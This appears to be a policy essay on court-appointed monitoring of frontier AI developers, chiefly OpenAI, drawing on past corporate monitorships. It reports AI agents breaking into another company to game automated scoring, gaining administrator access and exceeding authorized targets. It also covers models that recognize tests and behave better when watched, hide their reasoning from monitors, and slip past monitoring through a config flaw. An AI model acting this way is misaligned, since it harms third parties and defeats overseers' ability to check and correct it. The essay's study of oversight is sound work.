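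But equal access doesn't help if the company has blocked its own staff from using a model. OpenAI told the Hugging Face investigators that its researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that a monitor with equal access couldn't have used the model either. A decree would need a separate rule requiring the company to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let the monitor test it under secure conditions.

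Under the proposal, evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would also be on site continuously. Charnock and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and with the largest American banks, where federal examiners are permanently on site. A monitor who is always there doesn't have to negotiate a new visit after every incident, and the company has less chance to prepare for an inspection. But monitors who share an office with the company's staff for years may start to see things the company's way. Charnock and colleagues suggest having colleagues from outside the company review the embedded team's findings from time to time.

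A named senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings. If the response was inadequate, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The most serious cases could go to a government body, but Charnock and colleagues expect this to be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary.

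### What a decree would add and what it might harm

A decree could adopt most of this design but take away the company's power to end it or to restrict an investigation to one week in July. If OpenAI refused to hand over a set of logs, it would have to defend the refusal to a judge. The decree could also forbid retaliation against employees who spoke to the monitor. The last stage of escalation would no longer depend on the company's agreement, because the monitor would already report to the court or the state.

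The main danger is that employees would become less candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that even voluntary evaluators may cause staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. A court monitor would probably make this worse. An engineer who tells METR that a sandbox seems weak is helping to fix it, but the same remark to a court monitor could become evidence that OpenAI violated the decree, and families suing the company might try to obtain it. OpenAI's lawyers would want to prepare employees for interviews and sit in on them. Managers might tell staff to put less in writing, which would leave the company's own safety team with worse information as well.

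American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report safety problems in confidence to a program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them unless they involve a crime or an accident. A decree could similarly bar the state from seeking penalties over a near miss that OpenAI reports within two days and then corrects. The protection could exclude deliberate concealment and repeated failures, so that the company couldn't excuse a violation just by confessing to it. But a decree can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it, so private plaintiffs could still ask a court for the reports. Some loss of candor seems unavoidable, which would be a reason to rely more on logs and direct tests, since these don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

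### Apple and Michael Bromwich

Even a monitor with a court order can have trouble getting interviews. Judge Denise Cote's September 2013 injunction in the Apple e-books case provided for a monitor to review the company's antitrust policies and training for two years. She appointed Michael Bromwich in October, and he soon asked to meet senior executives and board members. Apple objected that some of them, including its design chief, Jony Ive, had nothing to do with e-books.

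Apple also relied on the wording of the injunction, which told the monitor to assess the company's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. Apple took this to mean he should wait until January 2014, when it would have finished revising the policies. Bromwich thought he should use the 90 days to learn how the company worked. By the end of the year Apple had let him interview only a small number of people, many of them lawyers. He told the court that in 20 years of oversight work he had never known a company to dictate whom he could interview.

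The argument over fees made things worse. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, and the antitrust lawyer who helped him charged $1,025. Apple argued that hourly pay gave Bromwich a financial reason to widen his investigation. In January 2014 it asked Cote to suspend the monitoring and disqualify Bromwich. She refused, and Apple appealed.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, paused the monitoring for about three weeks. In February, almost four months into Bromwich's two-year term, it let him continue, but on a narrow reading of his job that the government had accepted. He could assess Apple's compliance program and how the company taught it to employees, and could ask for relevant documents and interviews, but he couldn't investigate whether Apple's executives were obeying antitrust law.

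In May 2015 the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich, though the judges were troubled that he had filed a sworn statement alongside the government's arguments, since a monitor is supposed to serve the court. That October the Justice Department told Cote that Apple had put meaningful antitrust policies and training in place, despite a difficult relationship with the monitor, and she let the monitorship end on schedule.

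Apple failed to remove Bromwich, but it delayed his work and helped establish a narrow limit on what he could examine. A frontier developer could release a new model in the four months that Apple's dispute took, so a decree for OpenAI should settle the same points in advance. The decree should allow interviews from the day the monitor is appointed and list the groups the monitor can interview, including executives, safety staff, and the engineers who run training and evaluations. It should also let the monitor examine what employees do as well as what the company's policies require. A monitor with powers as narrow as Bromwich's could confirm that OpenAI had a good rule for stopping dangerous evaluations but could not check whether anyone had followed it.

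Deadlines matter as much as access rights. The committee in the Google search case had broad formal rights, yet months after the judgment it had no signed agreement for looking at source code. OpenAI could be given five working days to grant a monitor's request or refuse it in writing for a reason the decree lists. In a California court, the parties could agree beforehand on a referee to decide disputes within a week, and OpenAI would have to preserve the disputed records until then. Disagreements over fees should go through a separate process so that the company can challenge a bill without delaying an interview.

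OpenAI would be entitled to some protection in return. Apple saw Bromwich's request to meet almost everyone at the top of the company as a fishing expedition, and a monitor who interrupted a research team every day would do real harm. The decree could require the monitor to identify the obligation each request relates to, and limit the hours of an employee's time the monitor may take each month without the referee's permission. That limit should have an exception for serious incidents.

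### When full access is not enough

A monitor who could see everything OpenAI's own researchers see might still misjudge the models, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one of every 100 ordinary tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and always follows the rule in those. In 1,000 tests, a monitor would expect to find one violation instead of ten.

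OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Ivanov points out in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but couldn't properly evaluate its alignment, partly because the model recognized tests so often, a problem that more checkpoints wouldn't have solved.

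Evaluators get some warning when a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a harder case, in which researchers examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it recognized tests and changed its behavior without any sign of this in its written reasoning. So a monitor would have reason to ask for access to a model's internals even if the company offered every transcript it had.

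Records of ordinary work also help with this problem, since the model has less reason to think it is being tested, but a rare and dangerous situation may never come up in them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, and explains that each method has shortcomings. A monitor would have to compare the results of all of them and treat a model that does well on tests but behaves badly in the records as a warning sign.

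Visible reasoning may also become less useful. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The Hugging Face investigators relied on written reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack. The most common motive they found was to learn how the automated scoring worked in order to trick it. They would have known from the actions alone that the agents broke into another company, but they might have had to guess why, and it is hard to judge a repair without knowing the cause.

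The same change could undermine METR's reassuring conclusion about Anthropic. METR thought current models would struggle to defeat the monitoring because it would detect their planning. If later models can plan without writing anything down, the gaps that the METR employee found will matter more.

A monitor with access to training could watch for some of this. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can accidentally make models less open if an error in the training setup rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning. A decree could require the company to check for such errors, keep the raw reasoning as well as any summary, and tell the monitor when a new model writes out much less of its reasoning than the last one. If a new model did write out much less, the company could restrict what its agents can reach until it had another way to supervise them.

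Sometimes the monitor won't be able to give the judge a firm answer. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't be hiding misaligned goals and rated it "Uncertain." A decree should provide for that result. If the state has to prove that a model is dangerous, the company can keep using it while the question is unresolved. If the company has to prove that the model is safe, it may sit unused for months, because nobody yet knows how to prove that. OpenAI would be more likely to accept a compromise in which it could keep using the model, but the model would have no internet access or administrator rights until the monitor had better evidence.

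## Confidentiality and public reporting

A monitor with this much access would see almost everything OpenAI wants to keep from competitors, hackers and opposing lawyers. But the judge would need a report detailed enough to act on, and the public would want to know whether the company was keeping its promises. A decree has to specify who may read each piece of information, based on why it is secret.

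### Four kinds of secret

OpenAI could reasonably call most of what a monitor sees confidential, but a leak would hurt different people in each case.

| Secret | Example | Who a leak would hurt | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Which behavior OpenAI rewards in training, or how much computing power it used | Mainly OpenAI and its investors | A ban on competitors seeing or using it, with publication once it is out of date |
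| Model weights and security details | The weights, passwords, or an unrepaired gap in agent monitoring | OpenAI, its customers, and anyone a thief attacks with the model | Weights and passwords stay on the company's systems; the monitor describes a gap only after its repair |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | A transcript in which a model gives correct instructions for making a weapon | Potentially anyone | Very few readers, no copies and no later publication |
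| Privileged or personal material | Lawyers' advice about the Hugging Face attack, an employee's interview, a user's chats | The company in other lawsuits, or the person concerned | Separate screening for legal advice; no names or personal details in reports |

Some of these secrets become less sensitive over time. Describing a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring is dangerous until the company repairs it, but afterward may do little more than embarrass the company. Details of a training run also lose value as competitors catch up. A decree could therefore require OpenAI to justify again, after six months, anything it still wants to keep out of public reports, except instructions for a weapon, which would stay secret permanently.

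### Handling the evidence

Software companies already show their source code to competitors' experts in patent lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which experts read the code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices, take no electronic copies, and leave a record of every inspection. The model order used by the federal court in northern California also lets the owner object to an expert in advance. Experts may request printouts of short passages they need for the case, and the owner may watch the room only to prevent unauthorized copying.

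An AI monitor could work in much the same way. Suppose the monitor suspects that OpenAI ran evaluation agents without monitoring them in March.

1. *Vetting.* The monitor's staff pass background checks, disclose conflicts and accept limits on their next jobs. OpenAI has a few days to object to someone for a specific reason.
2. *Review on the premises.* Staff search the March logs in a locked room at OpenAI, on computers that never leave it.
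3. *Logged access.* The system records who opened which files, so that investigators can trace a leak.
4. *Limits on what leaves.* Someone checks notes and extracts for passwords, weapons instructions and personal details before staff take them out.
5. *A protective order.* The judge limits who may read the extracts and for what purpose. A lawyer who passes them to a competitor risks contempt.
6. *A sealed filing.* The monitor files its full findings with the court, which keeps them off the public docket.
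7. *A public version.* The monitor publishes the findings with the protected passages removed.

The patent rules would need some changes to suit AI monitoring. A patent expert usually knows which feature to look for, and the code doesn't change during the inspection. A monitor may have to search millions of records for a problem nobody has described, so a strict page limit on extracts would severely hinder the monitor's work.

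If OpenAI's managers could see the log of files the monitor had opened, they would know where the investigation was heading and could prepare the employees involved. An outside custodian should keep the log and show OpenAI the relevant entries only if there are signs of a leak. The custodian, rather than a company lawyer, could also check what material leaves the room, because the lawyer could hold back damaging evidence as well as dangerous instructions.

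Keeping the material at OpenAI protects it from weak security elsewhere. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A monitor holding OpenAI's files would be a much more attractive target than METR.

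OpenAI's own network isn't entirely safe either, given California's allegation that agents gained administrator access to critical systems there. The monitor's notes would be safest on computers inside the locked room with no connection to OpenAI's network or the internet.

### HSBC, Siemens and Capital One

A judge can order disclosure of a monitor's report despite security rules. The report's protection depends partly on the judge's role in the monitorship, as the HSBC dispute shows.

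HSBC agreed in 2012 to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering and to accept a monitor, while prosecutors held off on criminal charges. In January 2015 the monitor finished a report of about a thousand pages. An HSBC mortgage customer wrote to the judge asking to see it, and in 2016 the judge ordered its release with redactions. HSBC and the government appealed. In *United States v. HSBC*, the Second Circuit reversed the order because the report wasn't relevant to anything the judge had to do. His role was limited to a few procedural tasks and to ruling on disputes that came before him, and didn't include supervising the bank's reforms.

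The same court had reached the opposite result in 2014 in a case about jails in Erie County, New York. The county had settled a federal lawsuit over suicide prevention and medical care, and experts reported on its progress. Midpage's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017) explains that the results differed because Erie County's settlement gave the court power to oversee compliance, which gave the public a right to see the reports.

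A consent decree with OpenAI would be much closer to Erie County's settlement. California's courts also start from a presumption of openness. A judge there can seal a filing only after finding an overriding interest that publication would probably harm, and must seal no more than necessary. OpenAI could probably meet that test for model weights or weapons instructions, but it would have a harder time justifying sealing the fact that it missed a deadline.

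Journalists can also request a monitor's report from the government. Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed requested the HSBC report under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and the Justice Department withheld all of it, partly under an exemption for bank examinations. In *Leopold v. DOJ*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to rule for either side in March 2025 but later ruled for the department. The report stayed secret, but the dispute continued for years after the monitorship ended.

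100Reporters, a nonprofit news organization, had more success seeking records about Siemens. The German engineering company pleaded guilty in a foreign bribery case in 2008 and hired Theodor Waigel, a former German finance minister, as its monitor. He made more than 150 recommendations over four years and sent the Justice Department work plans and annual reports, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018).

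100Reporters requested the records in 2013. Waigel objected that he had promised Siemens confidentiality and that disclosure would threaten future monitors' access, Courthouse News reported. In 2018 the judge ruled that the Department of Justice had withheld too much. According to the department's *100Reporters LLC v. DOJ* (2018), the reason was that some documents mostly described the monitor's activities in general terms and contained few details of Siemens' business. The judge told the department to look again for parts it could release.

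Until then, companies could presume that what they gave a monitor would stay confidential, according to the law firm Weil's client note *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information* (2018). The Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to withhold business information in 2019, so Siemens might have a stronger case today. But the judge's distinction is still useful for AI, because a work plan can show the public what a monitor intends to check without revealing how the company trains its models.

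People suing a company can sometimes obtain an outside investigator's report on it. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers suing over the breach asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One objected that Mandiant had prepared it for the lawsuits, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. OpenAI would have an even weaker argument for withholding a monitor's report, since the monitor would be writing it to check compliance with a decree.

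### What OpenAI would risk by signing

Suppose a monitor found that OpenAI had released a ChatGPT update that had failed a test of how it responds to suicidal users. A family suing the company might read this in a public filing, request the monitor's report from a state, or demand OpenAI's copy in their own case. Even if a judge refused to give them the report, knowing that the test results existed would be a big advantage, because they could ask for the results and question the staff who had seen them.

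OpenAI's lawyers would be especially careful about sharing legal advice with a monitor. In 2004 a California appeals court held that the drug distributor McKesson had lost legal privilege over an internal investigation by sharing it with federal authorities, even though the authorities had agreed to keep it confidential. A decree should therefore let OpenAI withhold its lawyers' advice from the monitor. It should also make clear that logs, test results and engineers' messages don't become privileged just because someone copies a lawyer on the email.

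OpenAI might be less willing to settle if a monitor's candid reports could give other plaintiffs new evidence every few months. Companies usually settle to limit their legal risk, so OpenAI would have reason to demand fewer reports, vaguer findings or a monitor with a narrower job.

A state could offer other protections instead. The decree could provide that the monitor's findings aren't admissions, that reports identify employees only by role, and that the monitor won't volunteer as a witness in other cases. Federal decrees covering police departments often specify that the monitor isn't a public agency and that the monitor's own files aren't public records. OpenAI could ask for the same terms.

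None of this would bind a judge in a family's lawsuit, so a monitor who promised engineers complete confidentiality, as Waigel promised Siemens, might not be able to keep that promise. Explaining the limits before each interview would be more honest, even if some engineers then said less.

### Who controls the redactions

In the fall of 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

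METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got the conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed this evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

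Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing a method for speeding up AI development could put the public at risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence Anthropic would have redacted if competition weren't a concern. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers also lost the chance to examine it and disagree with METR's interpretation.

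A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it secret. He seems right, and a court decree would avoid the dispute by giving the judge access to the full report from the start.

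A company can also mislead readers through the wording of its public version. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

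Companies with broad redaction rights don't always use them. Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review of another part of the same risk report but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR (2025) compared redacted and full drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. But these arrangements let the company decide case by case how open to be, and it may be least open when the findings matter most.

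Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers narrow redaction rights while evaluators keep editorial control. They cite a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that would let a developer remove security-sensitive, privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. The proposal is a good start, but "commercially sensitive" could still cover most of what Anthropic removed in November.

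A decree could let a judge or referee make the final decision on redactions. OpenAI would have ten days to propose them and would have to say what kind of secret each one protected and whom publication would hurt. The monitor could accept or oppose them. Disputed passages would stay out of the public version until the judge or referee ruled, but the rest would be published on time. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to publish certain safety documents. If they redact anything, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the original information for five years.

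### One sealed report and one public report

Suppose the decree required OpenAI to monitor 99.5% of agents' actions during evaluations, and the court's monitor found that OpenAI had covered only 97% in March. The sealed report would identify the unmonitored jobs, explain how an agent could have exploited the gap, and include the relevant logs and messages. The public report would give both percentages, how long the lapse lasted, when OpenAI fixed it, and the result of a new test, none of which would help an attacker or a competitor much.

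Outsiders could not recalculate the 97% figure, but they could compare the public report with OpenAI's own statements, earlier reports, and incidents that other companies disclosed. If the monitor had reported no escapes in a month when a company like Hugging Face discovered a break-in, the monitor would need to explain the discrepancy.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. She adds that published evidence shows which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. By that standard, a short public report is adequate for a count of monitored actions, but much less satisfactory for a finding that an evaluation was good enough to catch a dangerous ability.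 For such a finding, the monitor should publish its methods and reasoning, and as much of the evidence as it safely can.

Several measures would make the public version easier to trust. The monitor should write it and be required to express the same degree of confidence as in the sealed version. A second expert could read both and state publicly whether the shorter public version was fair, much as METR did with Anthropic's drafts in 2025. The monitor could also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed report, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. If the court unsealed the report years later, anyone could use the hash to check that it was the original.

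State public-records laws complicate the plan because they generally apply to documents that state officials hold. If the monitor sent the sealed report to eleven attorneys general, journalists could request it under eleven different laws. California's law can exempt investigative files and trade secrets, but a decree can't create a new exemption. SB 53 exempts certain safety reports that developers send to the state's emergency services office, but that exemption wouldn't cover a monitor's report to the attorney general.

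Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act poses a further difficulty because it bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, which the law defines as something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. OpenAI could argue that an escaped agent doesn't fit that definition, but a Florida judge might still refuse to seal a report about one.

The states could reduce these risks by reading the sealed report in a secure room and keeping no copies. Their lawyers would then find it harder to compare reports over time or prepare a motion to enforce the decree, so they would need unrestricted access to the room. A court might also decide that the states controlled the report even if someone else stored it.

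National security rules could limit who reads even the sealed version. Federal law treats some information about nuclear weapons as classified regardless of who produces it, and only the federal government can grant the clearances needed to read it. Export rules can also require a license before a company shows certain technology to a foreign citizen, even inside the United States, which could affect a monitor recruiting from a small international field. If OpenAI tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the monitor might need a separate annex that only cleared staff could read. The state's lawyers and the judge would not automatically be allowed to see it, so the decree would need a condition they could enforce without reading it, such as keeping the model offline until a cleared reviewer confirmed in writing that its safeguards had passed.

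## Keeping pace with new models

A monitor's report on a model loses much of its value once the company replaces the model, and OpenAI replaces its models quickly. The table lists OpenAI's main language model releases from July to November 2026. The first five dates come from the company's index of releases, and the last comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

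| Date | Release | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | – |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 22 |

The average gap between releases was 26 days. Some of these releases would matter less to a monitor. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.1 Sol as almost as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price, so it probably added few new abilities. But a cheaper model can still affect safety, because a company can run five times as many agents for the same money.

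A model's release date isn't always clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model went first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying users over the following days. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to everyone on ChatGPT a month later. A decree that required a test "before release" would have to specify which date counted.

Releases also lag behind training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models sometime after Florida asked for an injunction on September 28, but released new models on three later dates. A monitor would have needed to start long before November to influence the November release.

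### How long the legal steps take

Past cases suggest that a monitor would struggle to start that early. Each step below took months.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From lawsuit to settlement | States and Meta, October 2023 to August 2026 | 34 months |
| From settlement to agreed technical targets | Meta's housing ads, June 2022 to January 2023 | More than 6 months |
| From judgment to the committee's first day | Google search, December 5, 2025 to March 30, 2026 | 115 days |
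| From appointment to a settled scope of work | Apple, October 2013 to February 2014 | Almost 4 months |
| From court order to the monitor's first report | Apple, September 2013 to April 2014 | 7 months |

Suppose a judge had entered a decree on July 9, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6. If the monitor had taken as long to start as Google's committee, it would have started work on November 1, after four more release dates. If its first report had taken as long as the one on Apple, it would have appeared in February 2027. Choosing the monitor and agreeing on its scope before the decree would save several months, but the monitor would still need time to learn OpenAI's systems.

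California and Delaware have already had this problem with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that their October 2025 agreements required the company to publish an annual report on progress toward its mission. The first report wasn't due until about a year later, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before then.

### How fast capabilities are growing

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continues, a company whose best model has a one-day time horizon when a judge enters a decree will have a model with a time horizon of about ten days a year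 later.

The trend seems fairly solid, but the horizon of any one model is less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would leave the yearly increase at roughly eight to thirteen times. But a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A decree therefore shouldn't make a duty depend on a model reaching a horizon of, say, 40 hours, since the parties could reasonably disagree about whether it had reached 20 or 80.

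A tenfold increase also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Progress on real work may be slower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a monitor would learn more about internal deployment from OpenAI's records of its own work than from benchmark scores.

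More importantly, time horizons measure the length of tasks, not the difficulty of oversight. A model that can work ten times as long doesn't need ten times as many monitors. It will probably produce longer logs and go longer between human checks, which makes a monitor's job harder. But a model could also become much harder to oversee without any change in its time horizon, for example by getting better at recognizing tests. The trend is a good reason to expect a monitor's findings to go out of date, but it isn't enough to predict when they will.

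### Microsoft's decree

The market for Microsoft's products changed a great deal while its decree was in force. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, partly by undermining the Netscape browser. They won at trial. In 2001 an appeals court upheld much of the decision but threw out an order to split the company in two. The department and nine states then settled. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the decree in November 2002, four and a half years after the lawsuit began, and imposed similar terms in the case of the states that had refused to settle.

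Microsoft chose one member of the decree's technical committee, the governments chose another, and those two chose the third. The members, Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter, could read source code and interview employees. They eventually had dozens of staff, many of them engineers. But they couldn't order Microsoft to do anything. The decree also barred them from testifying and kept their findings out of any enforcement proceeding, so the governments would have needed other evidence to prove a violation.

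The committee spent much of its time on communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers use to exchange data with Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had to license these protocols so that competitors could build servers that worked with Windows as well as its own did. It opened the licensing program on time in August 2002, but few companies signed up at first, and the technical documentation turned out to be incomplete and inaccurate. Microsoft's engineers had never needed it because they could read the source code.

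The committee tested the documentation by comparing it with how Windows behaved and by trying to build software from it. It reported errors to Microsoft, which fell behind on correcting them. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation and to extend this part of the decree by two years, to November 2009.

Most of the other terms were due to expire in November 2007. Several states asked for more time, but the Justice Department didn't. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended the decree to November 2009, mainly because Microsoft still hadn't finished the documentation more than five years after she entered the judgment. She stressed that the extension wasn't a punishment. In 2009 the parties agreed to another 18 months, and the decree ended in May 2011.

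By then the market looked very different. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of browser use in 2002, but Firefox and Google's Chrome had since taken a large share. Apple had launched the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. The decree covered software for personal computers, which it defined to exclude telephones. Windows still ran most personal computers, so the protocols remained useful, but much of the competition had moved to devices that the committee had no authority to examine.

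The committee was quicker with narrower problems. Google complained that the search feature in Windows Vista, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, disadvantaged competing search programs. Microsoft agreed that June to change the feature and did so in an update early the next year. This was reasonably fast for a company that released only two new desktop versions of Windows while the decree was in force, but OpenAI, at its recent pace, would make about 14 releases in the same year.

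Microsoft was more at fault than the committee for the documentation delays, because it had promised the documents and repeatedly missed its own schedules, though the judge didn't find that it had delayed on purpose. The committee deserves little of the blame, since it found the errors and kept testing. It might have tried building software from the documents sooner, which would have revealed how bad they were.

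The decree itself had two serious weaknesses. It set a date for offering the licenses but didn't define complete documentation, so the parties had to work that out while the five-year term was running. It also applied only to certain types of device, and the market changed soon afterward. A decree for OpenAI could avoid the first weakness by including a test that each required document or system must pass. The second is harder to avoid, because nobody knows what kind of AI system will matter most in 2030.

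### Staying current between reports

Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent team, which is the most direct solution. American meat inspection goes further, since a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. A permanent team at OpenAI would occupy scarce evaluators all year, and OpenAI's staff would have to keep supporting them. Difficult tests would also take just as long to run, so the team could still have a backlog.

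Advance notice would help the team decide what to do first. OpenAI could tell the monitor before starting a large training run, using a new model internally or releasing one. Because evaluators can test checkpoints during training, this work doesn't have to delay a release. OpenAI has also delayed releases for its own overseers. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its questions had caused others. A notice rule would require OpenAI to share launch plans, which are valuable secrets and change often. The rule could also miss updates that nobody considers a launch, like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025.

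If the monitor can't be there permanently, certain events could trigger a review. The triggers Charnock and colleagues suggest are major gains in capability, new tools, more computing power for each task, changes to monitoring, and serious incidents. This approach uses scarce experts when they are most useful, but it depends on the company to recognize and report these events. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A rule requiring OpenAI to report serious incidents might therefore not have produced a report in May.

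Small changes can also have large effects. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw METR found at Anthropic, in which changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring skipped it. No sensible list of triggers would include every setting. Unannounced inspections, which nuclear and food inspectors use, could catch some of these changes. The monitor's staff would need vetting and computer accounts well in advance, and a surprise inspection could still disrupt a training run.

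The decree also has to apply to models that don't exist when the parties sign it. Microsoft's decree named products such as Internet Explorer, Outlook Express and the company's Java software, along with their successors. It also needed its definition for new products, because Windows 7 came with neither Outlook Express nor Microsoft's Java software. A list of OpenAI's models would be outdated within weeks, so a decree should instead cover any model that reaches a certain level of capability, as the illustrative clause on agent monitoring does.

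But capability tests become outdated too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so the test can't measure how much better the next model is. The parties would have to keep paying for harder tests. Until they agreed on one, the decree could cover every model that got a top score. That rule would be simple, but it would eventually include many cheap and fairly ordinary models.

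Scheduled revisions, perhaps every six months, would let the parties replace such tests. The drawback is repeated negotiation, in which either side could use a technical update to win something unrelated. Scheduling a review also doesn't ensure that anything changes. OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework to a review at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September that the company hadn't updated the framework for 17 months. The framework didn't even reflect OpenAI's new corporate structure. To put pressure on both sides, a decree could have a referee choose between their final proposals if they missed a deadline.

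The parties could also require OpenAI to show that the monitor's last findings still apply to a new model before giving it the same permissions as the old one. OpenAI already produces some evidence of this kind. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the result holds up, a July warning about models attacking unauthorized targets would have been too pessimistic about Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The monitor would still want to repeat the test and check whether Astra had recognized that it was being tested.

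This rule would slow down harmless updates, and a large company could give a small team more evidence than it could review. The rule would also let OpenAI choose which tests to present first. Even so, it seems the best answer to frequent releases, because restrictions could apply to each new model before the monitor found a problem with it. OpenAI would probably accept the rule only if minor updates needed little more than a short statement and a few standard tests.

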